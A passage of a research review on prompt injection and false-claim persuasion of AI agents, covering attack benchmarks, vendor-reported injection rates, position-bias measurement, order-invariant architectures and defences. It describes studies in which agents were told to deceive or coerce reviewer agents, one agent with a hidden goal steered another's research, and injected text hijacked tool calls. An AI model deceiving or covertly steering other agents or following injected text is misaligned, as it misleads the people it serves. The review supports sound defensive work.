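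This is a sensible way to separate injection from ordinary misinformation, but it excludes many harmful falsehoods. If the harbour itself posted a false closure notice, it would fall outside the test, because a harbour is entitled to say whether its pier is open. An agent with a low score on MetaPI might therefore still miss a lie told by a source with a legitimate role in the task.

With no defences, attacks on DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded 50.0% of the time on AppWorld, 45.9% on VitaBench and 44.4% on Terminal-Bench. Many of the attacks counted as successful if the agent requested the harmful tool call with the right details, even if the call then failed. On AppWorld, attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, but still more than 20% of the time against each.

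Claude Sonnet 5 rarely followed the fixed text in Guo and colleagues' placement experiments, whereas MetaPI's attacker could revise each attack over up to 12 rounds. The tasks also differ, so revision may not explain the whole gap, but a model's score against fixed text is a poor predictor of how it will fare against a persistent attacker. Results also depend on the attacker's ability. When Wang and colleagues changed the model that wrote the attacks, the success rate ranged from 29% to 50% or more, and the lowest figure came from a model that refused to write injections.

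None of the eight defences tested combined strong security with strong performance on normal tasks. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after outside text, cut the attack success rate on AppWorld from 50.0% to 20.8% and roughly halved it on the other two benchmarks, but it also lowered the agent's normal task scores by 7 to 13 points. CaMeL, a security system built around the model, cut the attack success rate on AppWorld to zero, but the normal task score fell from 82.5% to 33.7%. CaMeL also made it difficult for some of the attacks to reach the agent.

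Wang and colleagues report results by "injection position", meaning whether the agent needed the text for its task or came across it incidentally. The average success rates for the two were similar. This comparison does not measure the effect of the agent reading the text early or late.

### When another agent does the persuading

Unlike a web page, another agent can answer an agent's objections. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one agent submit a proposal for a second agent to approve or reject. The proposals concerned data protection, computer code and a research report, and each contained a genuine reason for rejection. In some runs, the researchers told the proposer to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer. Each agent could send up to four messages. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini.

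An instruction to deceive raised the approval rate by 31.2 percentage points, an instruction to persuade honestly by 18.9, and an instruction to coerce by 5.7. The researchers decided which proposers got which instruction, so the instructions caused these increases. But part of each increase may come from asking more than once, because a proposer with one of these instructions could continue after a rejection, while a baseline run ended at the reviewer's first decision.

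Within the deception runs, reviewers approved 43% of proposals when the proposer made a false claim and 27% when it didn't. The researchers point out that this comparison is only observational, so the gap may not measure how much a lie helps. They assigned the instruction to deceive, but the proposer decided whether to lie.

A proposer might lie more often when approval is easier to get anyway. The models that lied most readily might also be the ones that argue best, in which case their approvals could be due to the arguments. A conversation stops once the reviewer approves, so a proposer that keeps being turned down has more chances to say something false, which could bias the result in the other direction.

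The breakdown by subject is a reason for caution. In the data protection reviews, approval rates were 48% with a false claim and 16% without one. In the code reviews, they were 48% and 44%. Even this small gap is hard to interpret. In most of the code review approvals without a recorded false claim, the proposer had made claims about the software's deployment that it had no way of knowing were true, and the reviewer repeated them as fact. The scoring counted a claim as false only if the scenario's documents contradicted it, so the group "without a false claim" included many claims that nobody could check. Claims of this kind misled security agents most reliably in Park and colleagues' experiments.

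The persuasion runs allow a second, rough comparison. Although the instructions forbade making things up, 57% of these transcripts contained a false claim, and those transcripts accounted for 62% of the approvals. Their approval rate was therefore only about 1.2 times that of the other transcripts, compared with 1.6 times in the deception runs. To measure the effect of a lie itself, the researchers would have to randomly assign two versions of a message that differ only in whether one statement is true.

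Reviewers handled open pressure better than false statements, which carry no obvious sign of manipulation. When they rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and usually said it did not affect their decision.

In another environment, two research agents worked side by side with a shared forum, and one had a hidden goal of steering the other towards an unproductive line of research. This is closer to the ferry agent's redirection, since the target already has a task and nobody asks it to approve anything. On average, targets changed direction 21.4 percentage points more often when the other agent had the hidden goal. The increase was more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both parts, but several other persuaders had little or no detectable effect. Persuaders had much less influence in shorter conversations. As with AgentLAB, a longer conversation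 gives the persuader more attempts as well as later ones.

### What developers report about their own models

AI companies usually publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's cards include success rates for prompt injection, some from a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. The figures below come from two articles in The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and from a VentureBeat article on the Opus 4.6 card.

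| Model | Test | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not specified | Not specified | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | Not specified | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | Not specified | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
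| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan | 1 | Not specified | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan | 10 | Not specified | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan | 100 | Not specified | 63% |

The Opus 4.6 rows show that attackers never hijacked the model within 200 attempts in the coding setting, but usually succeeded within 200 attempts when it used a graphical interface. Quoting either figure without the setting and the number of attempts could make the model seem much safer or much more vulnerable than it is.

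It isn't possible to convert a rate for one number of attempts into a rate for another, either. If attempts were independent and each had a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios were probably easy to break while others resisted repeated attacks, so the average first-attempt success rate doesn't describe either group.

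Opus 5's results are a big improvement on earlier models, but zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence. More importantly for the ferry agent, these tests cover hidden instructions rather than false claims. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, never obeyed Rashidi's planted instruction but sometimes acted on the false safety warnings in fake reviews.

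Anthropic's later models seem to have kept these gains. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported in its *System Card* (2026). The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model up to that point on the external benchmark.

In the 2025 Gray Swan comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave way at rates as high as 92%, but both models are now old. Of their successors, GPT-5.6 rarely followed planted instructions in Guo and colleagues' experiments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed most of those planted in coding tasks.

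### Why the rates can't be ranked

DeepSeek V4 Flash's 50% on MetaPI and DeepSeek-R1's 43% on TRAP don't show that V4 Flash is easier to mislead, because the two tests used different attacks. The MetaPI attacker could revise its text and aimed to cause a harmful tool call, while the TRAP text was fixed and only had to get the agent to click. The table compares the four research benchmarks on these points.

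| Study | What counts as success | Attacker's opportunities | Comparison of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korgul and colleagues | One click | One fixed text per run | Four places on one website |
| Jiang and colleagues | The attacker's whole aim | Several turns, adjusted to the agent | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Usually a harmful tool call | Up to 12 rounds of revision | Needed or incidental text |
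| Smith and colleagues | Approval, in the review tests | Up to four messages | None |

Comparing models within one of these tests is more reliable than comparing them across tests, provided every model faced the same attacks. If the attacker adapts to each model, the attacks will differ slightly.

Anthropic's cards report results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, but not by position. TRAP comes closest to testing position. Korgul and colleagues planted text in four places on the LinkedIn copy. When the task didn't tell the agent where to look, success rates ranged from 4% to 52%. That spread is far larger than in any of the controlled placement experiments. But the four places held different kinds of content, and an agent might never open some of them, so the spread could come entirely from what agents chose to read.

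None of these tests moves the same text from an early step to a late one. MetaPI could probably do this most easily, because it already records what an agent reads at each step and can put text back at a chosen point. However, its published results don't break success down by step.

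## How can a dependence on position be measured and removed?

A developer can test whether an agent depends on position by planting the same text in several places and comparing the results, which is called position-invariant evaluation. A test that reports only average accuracy can miss most of the effect. Removing the dependence is harder. Some methods guarantee that a model gives the same answer regardless of the order of its sources, but researchers have mostly tested them on small models and multiple-choice questions.

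### Setting up the test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the ferry agent is easier to mislead when the false closure notice comes late. The test has four parts:

1. *Fix the content.* The notice keeps the same wording, date and apparent source in every run, and the other pages stay the same.
2. *Vary the position.* The developer changes one kind of lateness at a time, for example by moving the notice from the top of a page to the bottom. To vary the step, the developer has to control the order in which the agent opens its pages, as Guo and colleagues did with their 24 reading orders.
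3. *Confirm that the agent read it.* The log of tool outputs shows whether the notice entered the context, which the developer needs to know to calculate a conditional success rate.
4. *Repeat each trial.* One run at each position says little, because answers vary by chance. Some runs should leave the notice out, for comparison.

The developer then reports how often the notice misled the agent at each position, which position was worst, and the gap between the best and worst. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, define the gap for accuracy as

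gap = accuracy at the best position − accuracy at the worst position.

The remaining measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that change when the position changes. It requires pairs of runs on the same task, and it should include only pairs in which the agent read the notice both times.

Small samples exaggerate the gap between the best and worst positions, because choosing the extremes makes random variation look like an effect. If the notice misled the agent half the time at each of five positions, and the developer ran 100 independent trials at each, the expected gap would still be about 12 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 350 independent runs at each position, compared with the 20 at each step in Rashidi's experiment.

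### One hundred questions in two orders

The gap can also greatly understate the dependence on position. If a model answers 100 questions with the same documents in two different orders and gets 80 right in each order, the gap is zero, even if the order changed which questions it got right.

| | Right in second order | Wrong in second order | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right in first order | 65 | 15 | 80 |
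| Wrong in first order | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% in both orders, so the gap is zero, but the model goes from right to wrong on 15 questions and from wrong to right on another 15. The flip rate is therefore at least 30%, and it could be as high as 35% because the model might give different wrong answers to the five questions it gets wrong in both orders.

The two accuracy figures don't show how often the order changes whether an answer is correct. If 80 of 100 answers are right in each order, the number right in both could be anywhere from 60 to 80, and correctness could change on anywhere from 0 to 40 questions.

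McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, therefore report two more figures. "Best of 2", the share of questions the model gets right in at least one order, is 95% here. "Worst of 2", the share it gets right in both orders, is 65%. The second figure matters more for security because it is the model's accuracy when an attacker can choose the worse order for each question.

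Thirty changes still don't prove that order matters. A model with an 80% chance of getting any question right each time, whatever the order, would on average get 64 questions right both times, 16 only the first time, 16 only the second time and 4 neither time. These counts nearly match the table above, even though order has no effect on this model. The developer can check by asking every question twice in the *same* order. If correctness then changes on 12 questions, reordering accounts for about 18 of the 30 changes. Huang and Zhang made the same kind of correction when they subtracted the flips that happened without a challenge.

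### Changes that average out

Large changes on individual questions do cancel out in real models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. They ran each question 20 times with this text, using ten different samples of it, and 20 times without. For each question i, they calculated the change in accuracy, Δᵢ, and then the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

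instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N.

They also measured worst-tail degradation, the average drop in accuracy among the 10% of questions that the added text harmed most. Both measures would be above zero by chance alone, so the researchers estimated the chance effect by resampling the runs without added text, and subtracted it. The table shows their results on MMLU-Pro for models with reasoning turned off.

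| Model | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Adding meaningless text didn't change GPT-4.1's overall accuracy, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 points on the questions it harmed most. Because the text had no meaning, persuasion can't explain the drop.

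The affected questions differed from model to model. Across pairs of models, the average correlation between the changes was zero, so a developer can't assume that questions fragile for one model are fragile for another. Questions on which a model was unsure tended to change more, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether they would change for better or worse. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4.

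This experiment added text without reordering it, so it doesn't measure an order effect, but it does show why a test for one should keep the amount of text constant. A developer might make the closure notice late by putting extra pages before it. That changes the amount of text as well as the notice's position, and even ten tokens of made-up words caused some instability in the experiment. A fairer comparison includes the extra pages in both conditions and moves only the notice, putting it before those pages in one and after them in the other.

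### Verdicts with no right answer

A flip rate doesn't require a correct answer, so it can also measure order effects in matters of judgement. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) used 200 moral dilemmas, each with one consideration for an action and one against. They varied which consideration came first and whether a simulated user gave both in one message or in two successive ones. Some conversations also included the user's own opinion or further considerations, which brought the total to 48,000 conversations with four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

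Swapping the order of the considerations reversed the verdict in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting them over two messages, instead of giving them together, reversed it in 10% to 24%. All four models tended to favour whichever consideration came later, but this recency effect was statistically significant only when the considerations came in separate messages.

This is some of the best evidence that fairly recent models favour late material. The models could reply after the first consideration, but having already given some advice did not stop them from moving towards the second. This counts against the idea, suggested by the debate experiments, that models defend what they have already said.

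However, the later consideration came from the user. The researchers acknowledge that order could hint at the user's view, since someone who raises an objection after hearing a model's advice may seem to be leaning against it. A web page that the ferry agent happens to open ninth gives no such hint. The study therefore supports testing late tool outputs, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

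Tennant and colleagues used settings that make a model's output nearly repeatable, but ran each conversation only once because more runs would have cost too much. Some of the reversals may therefore be random. But random reversals should go both ways about equally often, so randomness wouldn't explain why all four models favoured the later consideration.

The models' average verdicts also stayed the same when the user talked about the weather. That is reassuring, but averages can hide a lot, as the experiment with made-up words shows.

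### The surrounding text

How much position matters can depend on what else is in the context. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on school-level maths problems placed in the middle or at the end of long texts. The texts were about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long and were filled with other maths problems with worked solutions, other problems without solutions, or unrelated prose.

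At the longest length, with worked solutions as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems placed at the end and 8% of those placed in the middle. Averaging the two gives 52%, which is far from the accuracy at either position. When the filler was unrelated prose, the same model scored 2 points higher in the middle than at the end.

Newer models seemed much less sensitive to position when the filler was worked solutions. At the longest length, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 stayed within 4 points of their end-position accuracy, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro dropped by 32 points. When the filler was unsolved problems, all four models did 16 to 56 points worse in the middle at every length.

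The models seem to do worse in the middle because they often solve the wrong problem. Among the five older models, 76% of the errors in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. Adding a second copy of the right problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their end-position accuracy at 8,000 tokens. At the longest length, this fully worked for only two of the four older models tested. The copy also repeats the problem, so the improvement isn't purely an effect of position.

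Although the experiment moved the task rather than a false claim, its finding about filler also applies to tests of late-context persuasion. A developer who surrounds the closure notice with encyclopedia articles might find no position effect, then deploy the agent to read timetables, service notices and reviews, which contain much more that could confuse it.

Each condition had only 50 problems, which gives a margin of error of up to about 14 points, so only the largest effects are clear. Six of the 27 drops measured with worked solutions as filler were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

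Few developers could learn about a model's dependence on position from existing benchmarks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues examined 11 long-context benchmarks and found none that controlled a reasoning task's position, the surrounding text and the length together. The main results tables for four recent model releases also omitted the usual position-controlled tests.

### How large is the gap in current models?

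The accuracy gap between positions is now small when a model has to find a fact in a set of documents. Li and colleagues repeated the *Lost in the Middle* design with 20 documents in each of four languages, moving the document with the answer between five positions. With reasoning turned off, the average gap was 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 4.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. In the original experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points.

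Turning reasoning on made accuracy more even across positions in the two DeepSeek models the researchers tested, and they call such models "nearly immune to position bias". They also looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38% of these, the version without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents. This is encouraging for the ferry agent, which has the same problem.

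But "nearly immune" is too strong a conclusion from these measurements. Li and colleagues report the gap in average accuracy, which can be zero even when many answers change, as 30 do in the 100-question example. Tennant and colleagues' models still reversed at least 13% of their verdicts with reasoning turned on, though those questions had no right answer, which probably makes a model easier to sway. We can't tell how much of the position effect remains until someone reports flip rates for strong reasoning models on factual conflicts.

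### Asking in every order

The most direct way to remove an order effect is to run the model on every possible order and take the most common answer. The set of orders is the same however the material arrives, so the result doesn't depend on the original order, except when there is a tie.

The number of runs needed to test every order rises very quickly. With k items there are k! orders (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), so four items need 24 runs, five need 120 and ten need more than 3.6 million. Using only rotations, which move the first item to the end each time, takes k runs, but the answer can still depend on the starting order. Three documents in the order ABC produce the rotations ABC, BCA and CAB, while the order ACB produces ACB, CBA and BAC, an entirely different set.

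*Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared voting over rotations with voting over all orders on multiple-choice questions. Both gave better results than a single run, and voting over all orders gave the best results.

Voting helps only when the model is right in most orders. In the 100-question example, the model is right in one order and wrong in the other on 30 questions. Breaking each tie at random would give an expected 65 + 15 = 80 right answers, the same as before. For the ferry agent, knowing that its answers differ may be more useful than voting. If the agent decides the route is open when the timetable comes last and closed when the notice comes last, it has good reason to look for a third source before paying.

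### Hiding the order from the model

Another approach changes how the model processes its input so that order can't affect the answer. In symbols,

f(reordered input) = f(input),

where f is the model. McIlroy-Young and colleagues achieve this with set-based prompting, which works on a model that is already trained. Attention adds up weighted terms, and a sum is the same in any order, so the model can tell what came first only from its position encoding and its causal mask. Set-based prompting changes both.

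Suppose the ferry agent's context has 100 tokens of introduction, a 300-token timetable, a 50-token closure notice and then a question. Normally the timetable has positions 101 to 400 and the notice 401 to 450. Under set-based prompting, both start at position 101, and the question starts at 401, just after the longer of the two. The new mask stops the timetable and the notice from drawing on each other, while the question and the answer can draw on both. If the timetable and the notice swap places, every token keeps the same position number and can draw on the same other tokens, so the calculation is the same.

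McIlroy-Young and colleagues proved this for any number of passages and tested the method on models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, all smaller than 70 billion parameters. On a set of common-sense questions, accuracy with the method stayed between the worst-of-2 and best-of-2 scores for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct. When they compared the method with all 24 orders of the options in MMLU questions, the Llama 2 models did about as well with it as in a typical order, or better, while Llama 3 did as badly as in its worst order.

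The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar format causes some of this loss. A model also loses information when it can't use one passage to interpret another. If a notice says "the 9:40 sailing above no longer runs", the model can connect it to the timetable only later, when it processes the question or writes its answer. In a test with ten documents, the best results seemed to come from splitting them into a few groups and hiding the order only within each group. The model can still see the order of the groups, so the guarantee no longer covers all ten documents.

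Training can recover the lost accuracy. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on MMLU questions in the set-based format. On common-sense questions not used in training, both models scored higher than their best of 2 before training. Rewarding the model for a clear margin between the right answer and the best wrong one worked, but the standard training method reduced accuracy.

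Set-based prompting makes chat models behave more like they did before chat training, and Brown and McIlroy suggest that their training method may also undo some of the chat training. This could matter for agents because developers use chat training to teach models to distrust instructions in tool outputs. Nobody seems to have checked whether models still distrust those instructions under either method.

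### Set-LLM

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) goes further and removes the causal mask from the whole prompt. Tokens in the prompt can then draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, except that the items in a set still can't draw on each other. Because this is a bigger change, the model needs training before it works well. The researchers trained five models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and tested them on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA, one of the four, for 24 of the 120 possible orders of the five options. "Worst order" counts a question as right only if the model got it right in every order tried.

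| Base model | Ordinary: average order | Ordinary: worst order | Ordinary: vote over orders | Set-LLM: any order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74.5% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 2B | 77.9% | 68.5% | 78.7% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.3% | 74.9% | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.5% | 79.1% | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 77.9% | 84.1% | 85.3% |

Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's worst-order accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and its average accuracy in 18. Using a single run, it also beat voting in 16. The guarantee needed more precise arithmetic than these models normally use, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers.

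These are strong results for small models choosing between short options. Egressy and Stühmer suggest using the method for sets of documents, but they did not test this. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes a system that recommends films and books using Mistral 7B or Llama 3.2 3B, with similar changes to the mask and positions. It produced nearly the same ranking whatever order the items came in.

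### Training on difficult orders

A developer can also train the model to handle badly ordered input without changing its architecture. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *PEARL* for prompts that contain several worked examples of a task. During training, a small second network searches for an order of the examples in which the model does badly, and the model learns to do better with that order. Training alternates between the two, and the developer discards the second network afterward.

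The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 13 tasks and tested it on four others, trying every order of the examples in the prompt. With four examples, the average score in the worst order was 30.6 after ordinary training and 39.6 after PEARL. Shuffling the examples during ordinary training raised it only to 31.8. PEARL also raised the average over all orders from 59.7 to 63.1. On Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, PEARL raised worst-order scores by more than 10% in relative terms when the prompt had three or more examples.

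PEARL doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore order, and the remaining gap is large. After training, Llama 3 8B scored 23.5 points lower in the worst order than on average, compared with 29.1 before. PEARL's advantage is that the trained model needs no extra calls or special format. But learning to ignore the order of worked examples may not help a model ignore the order of contradictory web pages, and the researchers did not test whether it does.

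### What invariance leaves unsolved

A model can ignore order and still believe a false claim. An agent that believed the closure notice in every run would have a gap of zero and a flip rate of zero. A report therefore needs to give the rate at each position as well as the differences between positions. Zendel and colleagues' false safety warnings misled Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 77% of the time even at the position where they were least effective, so equalizing the rates across positions would not have made that model safe.

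Sometimes the agent needs to know the order of what it reads, for example to tell which of the traveller's requests is the latest or whether it has already paid. Methods that hide order therefore suit material whose order does not matter, such as the results of one search or the reviews on one page.

Changes to the mask or position encoding are much harder to apply across the steps of a task. The ferry agent may have opened the harbour's website because of something in the timetable. By then it has already acted on what it read first, and changing the mask can't undo an action such as a payment. Developers who use a closed model through its provider's interface generally can't change its mask or position encoding, so for now they can only test for position dependence, rerun the model or reorder the material.

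A test can reveal a weakness without identifying its cause. If the notice does more harm just before booking, the agent might have a recency bias or, like Zhu and colleagues' research agents, it might have too little time left to check. To find out, the developer could rerun the late condition and give the agent a few extra steps before booking. If the agent then goes back to the operator's page and the notice misleads it less often, hiding the order of the pages would not have fixed the problem.

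## Which safeguards still help once an agent has been persuaded?

Two kinds of safeguard can still help once an agent has accepted a false claim. One makes the agent check the claim against other evidence before acting, and the other limits what the agent can do. Most published defences act earlier, by trying to stop agents from obeying instructions in outside text. Some do this very well, but a false claim contains no instruction for the agent to ignore.

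Filters screen outside text before the agent reads it, but in the tests with fake reviews they let most false warnings through. The table lists defences that act after this screening.

| Defence | Where it acts | Against planted instructions | Against false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the task | In the context, below outside text | Helps, but unevenly | Unlikely to help |
| Labels and structured formats | In the context, around outside text | Helps somewhat | Can show who made a claim, not whether it is true |
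| Training to rank or resist instructions | In the model's weights | Strong in some recent models | Little help |
| Editing internal states | In the model's calculations | Helps in small open models | Untested |
| Checking claims | Before the agent relies on a claim | Not designed for this | Helps if good evidence exists |
| Limits on actions | When the agent acts | Reduces the damage | Reduces some of the damage |
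| Separating plans from data | When the agent chooses and fills in its actions | Strong | Only under strict rules |

### Restating the task

A developer can repeat the user's request below each tool output, so that the request gains any extra influence that late text has. In the red-team tests, this usually made attacks less successful, but it could also make the agent worse at normal tasks.

Whether repeating the user's request helps depends on the model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, under attack in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, repeating the request raised the share of user tasks GPT-4o completed from 60.9% to 69.9% but lowered another model's from 47.3% to 43.1%. GPT-4o improved most on office tasks, from 50.2% to 76.5%, and hardly changed on Slack tasks.

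Those figures measure how often agents finished the user's work, not how often they obeyed the attacker. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports both for the same benchmark. With the request repeated, agents completed 76.4% of user tasks under attack, but 29.9% of the attacks still succeeded. As a rough comparison, *AgentDojo* originally measured a 47.7% attack success rate against GPT-4o with no defence. The set-ups may differ, so the gap can't be attributed to repetition alone.

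A restated request also helps less when it is vague, because repeating "do everything on this online to-do list" doesn't help the agent work out which items the user wanted. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted user tasks by how much they left to outside material. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside text decide what to do, as in the to-do list example, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of more specific requests.

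The request "Book the Saturday ferry" is specific, but it doesn't contradict a notice saying that the route has closed, so an agent can remember the request and still conclude that it can't be done. Order-invariant models can be misled in the same way. A developer could also repeat a rule, such as "confirm any closure with the operator", but these tests repeated only the request.

### Labels, formats and ranked instructions

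Source labels mark which parts of the context came from outside. One version, spotlighting, raised GPT-4o's task completion under attack from 60.9% to 66.2% in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a smaller gain than repeating the request produced. Ma and colleagues count spotlighting among the less effective defences they tested.

A label helps only if the model takes it into account. Developers therefore train models to respect the order of authority among system prompts, users and outside text. This seems to work well in some recent models. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that only 0.2% of 935 planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, which they credit to the model's training.

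The same agent did far worse against false data. Choi and colleagues also ran 108 attacks that disguised false values as information from a trusted source, such as the name of an email's sender, and 49.1% succeeded. A ranking of whose instructions to follow doesn't tell a model whose facts to believe.

Mou and colleagues found that the same attacks succeeded substantially less often when a tool's output was in JSON or YAML, which put each item of data in a labelled field, than when it was in free-form text. The paper shows the rates only in a chart. The researchers suggest that models are more likely to treat text as an instruction when nothing marks where the data begins and ends.

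Structured output is an easy improvement, but models don't read it as strictly as ordinary software does. When Choi and colleagues tested six models on JSON data, the models reported the attacker's false value in 31% to 43% of cases. Adding a random code to the name of each genuine field, and telling the model to trust only fields with that code, cut the rate to 3% or less. With this protection, the ferry agent would have better evidence that the closure notice came from the harbour's website, but the notice could still be wrong about the pier.

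### Training agents to resist attacks

Mou and colleagues also used their simulated environments to train two small models. They built 1,040 training cases in 60 environments, none of which appears in their benchmark. They first fine-tuned the models on successful runs without attacks, then used reinforcement learning in environments that contained planted instructions. The reward was

reward = score on the user's task − score on the attacker's task.

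An agent that does nothing earns zero, so it can't do well by stopping whenever it sees something suspicious.

| Model | ToolHazard: user's task | ToolHazard: attack success | AgentDojo: user's task | AgentDojo: attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 67.6% | 36.1% | 43.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned only | 74.2% | 22.5% | 45.8% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, full training | 75.9% | 18.1% | 52.1% | 18.3% |
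| Qwen3-4B, original | 38.2% | 25.1% | 30.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned only | 67.3% | 29.9% | 37.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, full training | 70.7% | 22.8% | 41.7% | 7.2% |

The AgentDojo results are more convincing because other researchers built that benchmark. Full training lowered both models' attack success rates on it and improved their work for the user. On ToolHazard's own test, the smaller model's rate fell by only 2.3 points. Fine-tuning alone made that model easier to hijack, probably because an agent that gets better at using tools also gets better at carrying out the attacker's instruction. Even after full training, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded nearly one time in five.

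Training an agent on more attacks does not guarantee that it will become more resistant. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which researchers used two automated tools to collect successful attacks on Qwen3-4B, trained one copy of the model on each tool's collection, and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen.

The most effective attack against the copy trained on 7,132 attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%). No attack succeeded on more than 11 tasks (27.5%) against the copy trained on 4,282. If the runs were independent and the two copies equally resistant, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the study's three other comparisons, so chance is a less likely explanation.

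This result compares two trained copies of the model, on 40 tasks the researchers chose because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the original model. It therefore doesn't show that training on attacks made the model worse than no training. According to the researchers, the larger collection taught the model little about other kinds of attack because it consisted mostly of rewordings of a few. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a clearer case of harm from another study, in which adding a narrow set of attacks to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

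The researchers in Zorz's report also developed their own training method, PIPETTE. It uses more varied attacks and teaches the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of normal tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.9%.

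Asking whether an action serves the user is a good way to catch an instruction to forward someone's email. It is much less likely to catch the closure notice, because an agent that believes the ferry isn't running could reasonably decide that booking a flight best serves the traveller.

### Editing the model's internal state

Another defence leaves the model's weights alone and changes its calculations while it runs. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, compared these states in runs where an agent obeyed a planted instruction and runs where it resisted. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, d, associated with obeying. They then edited a state h by the rule

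h ← h − λ × max(0, ⟨h, d⟩ − μ) × d,

where ⟨h, d⟩ measures how far the state points in that direction, μ is the average for harmless prompts, and λ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the harmless average is 2 and a state measures 5. With λ = 1, the edit brings it back to 2. A state that measures 1 stays as it is.

The researchers applied the edit at different positions in 96 AgentDojo runs for each of two models.

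| Position of the edit | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---:|---:|
| No edit | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Just before the agent's next action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| On the injected text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
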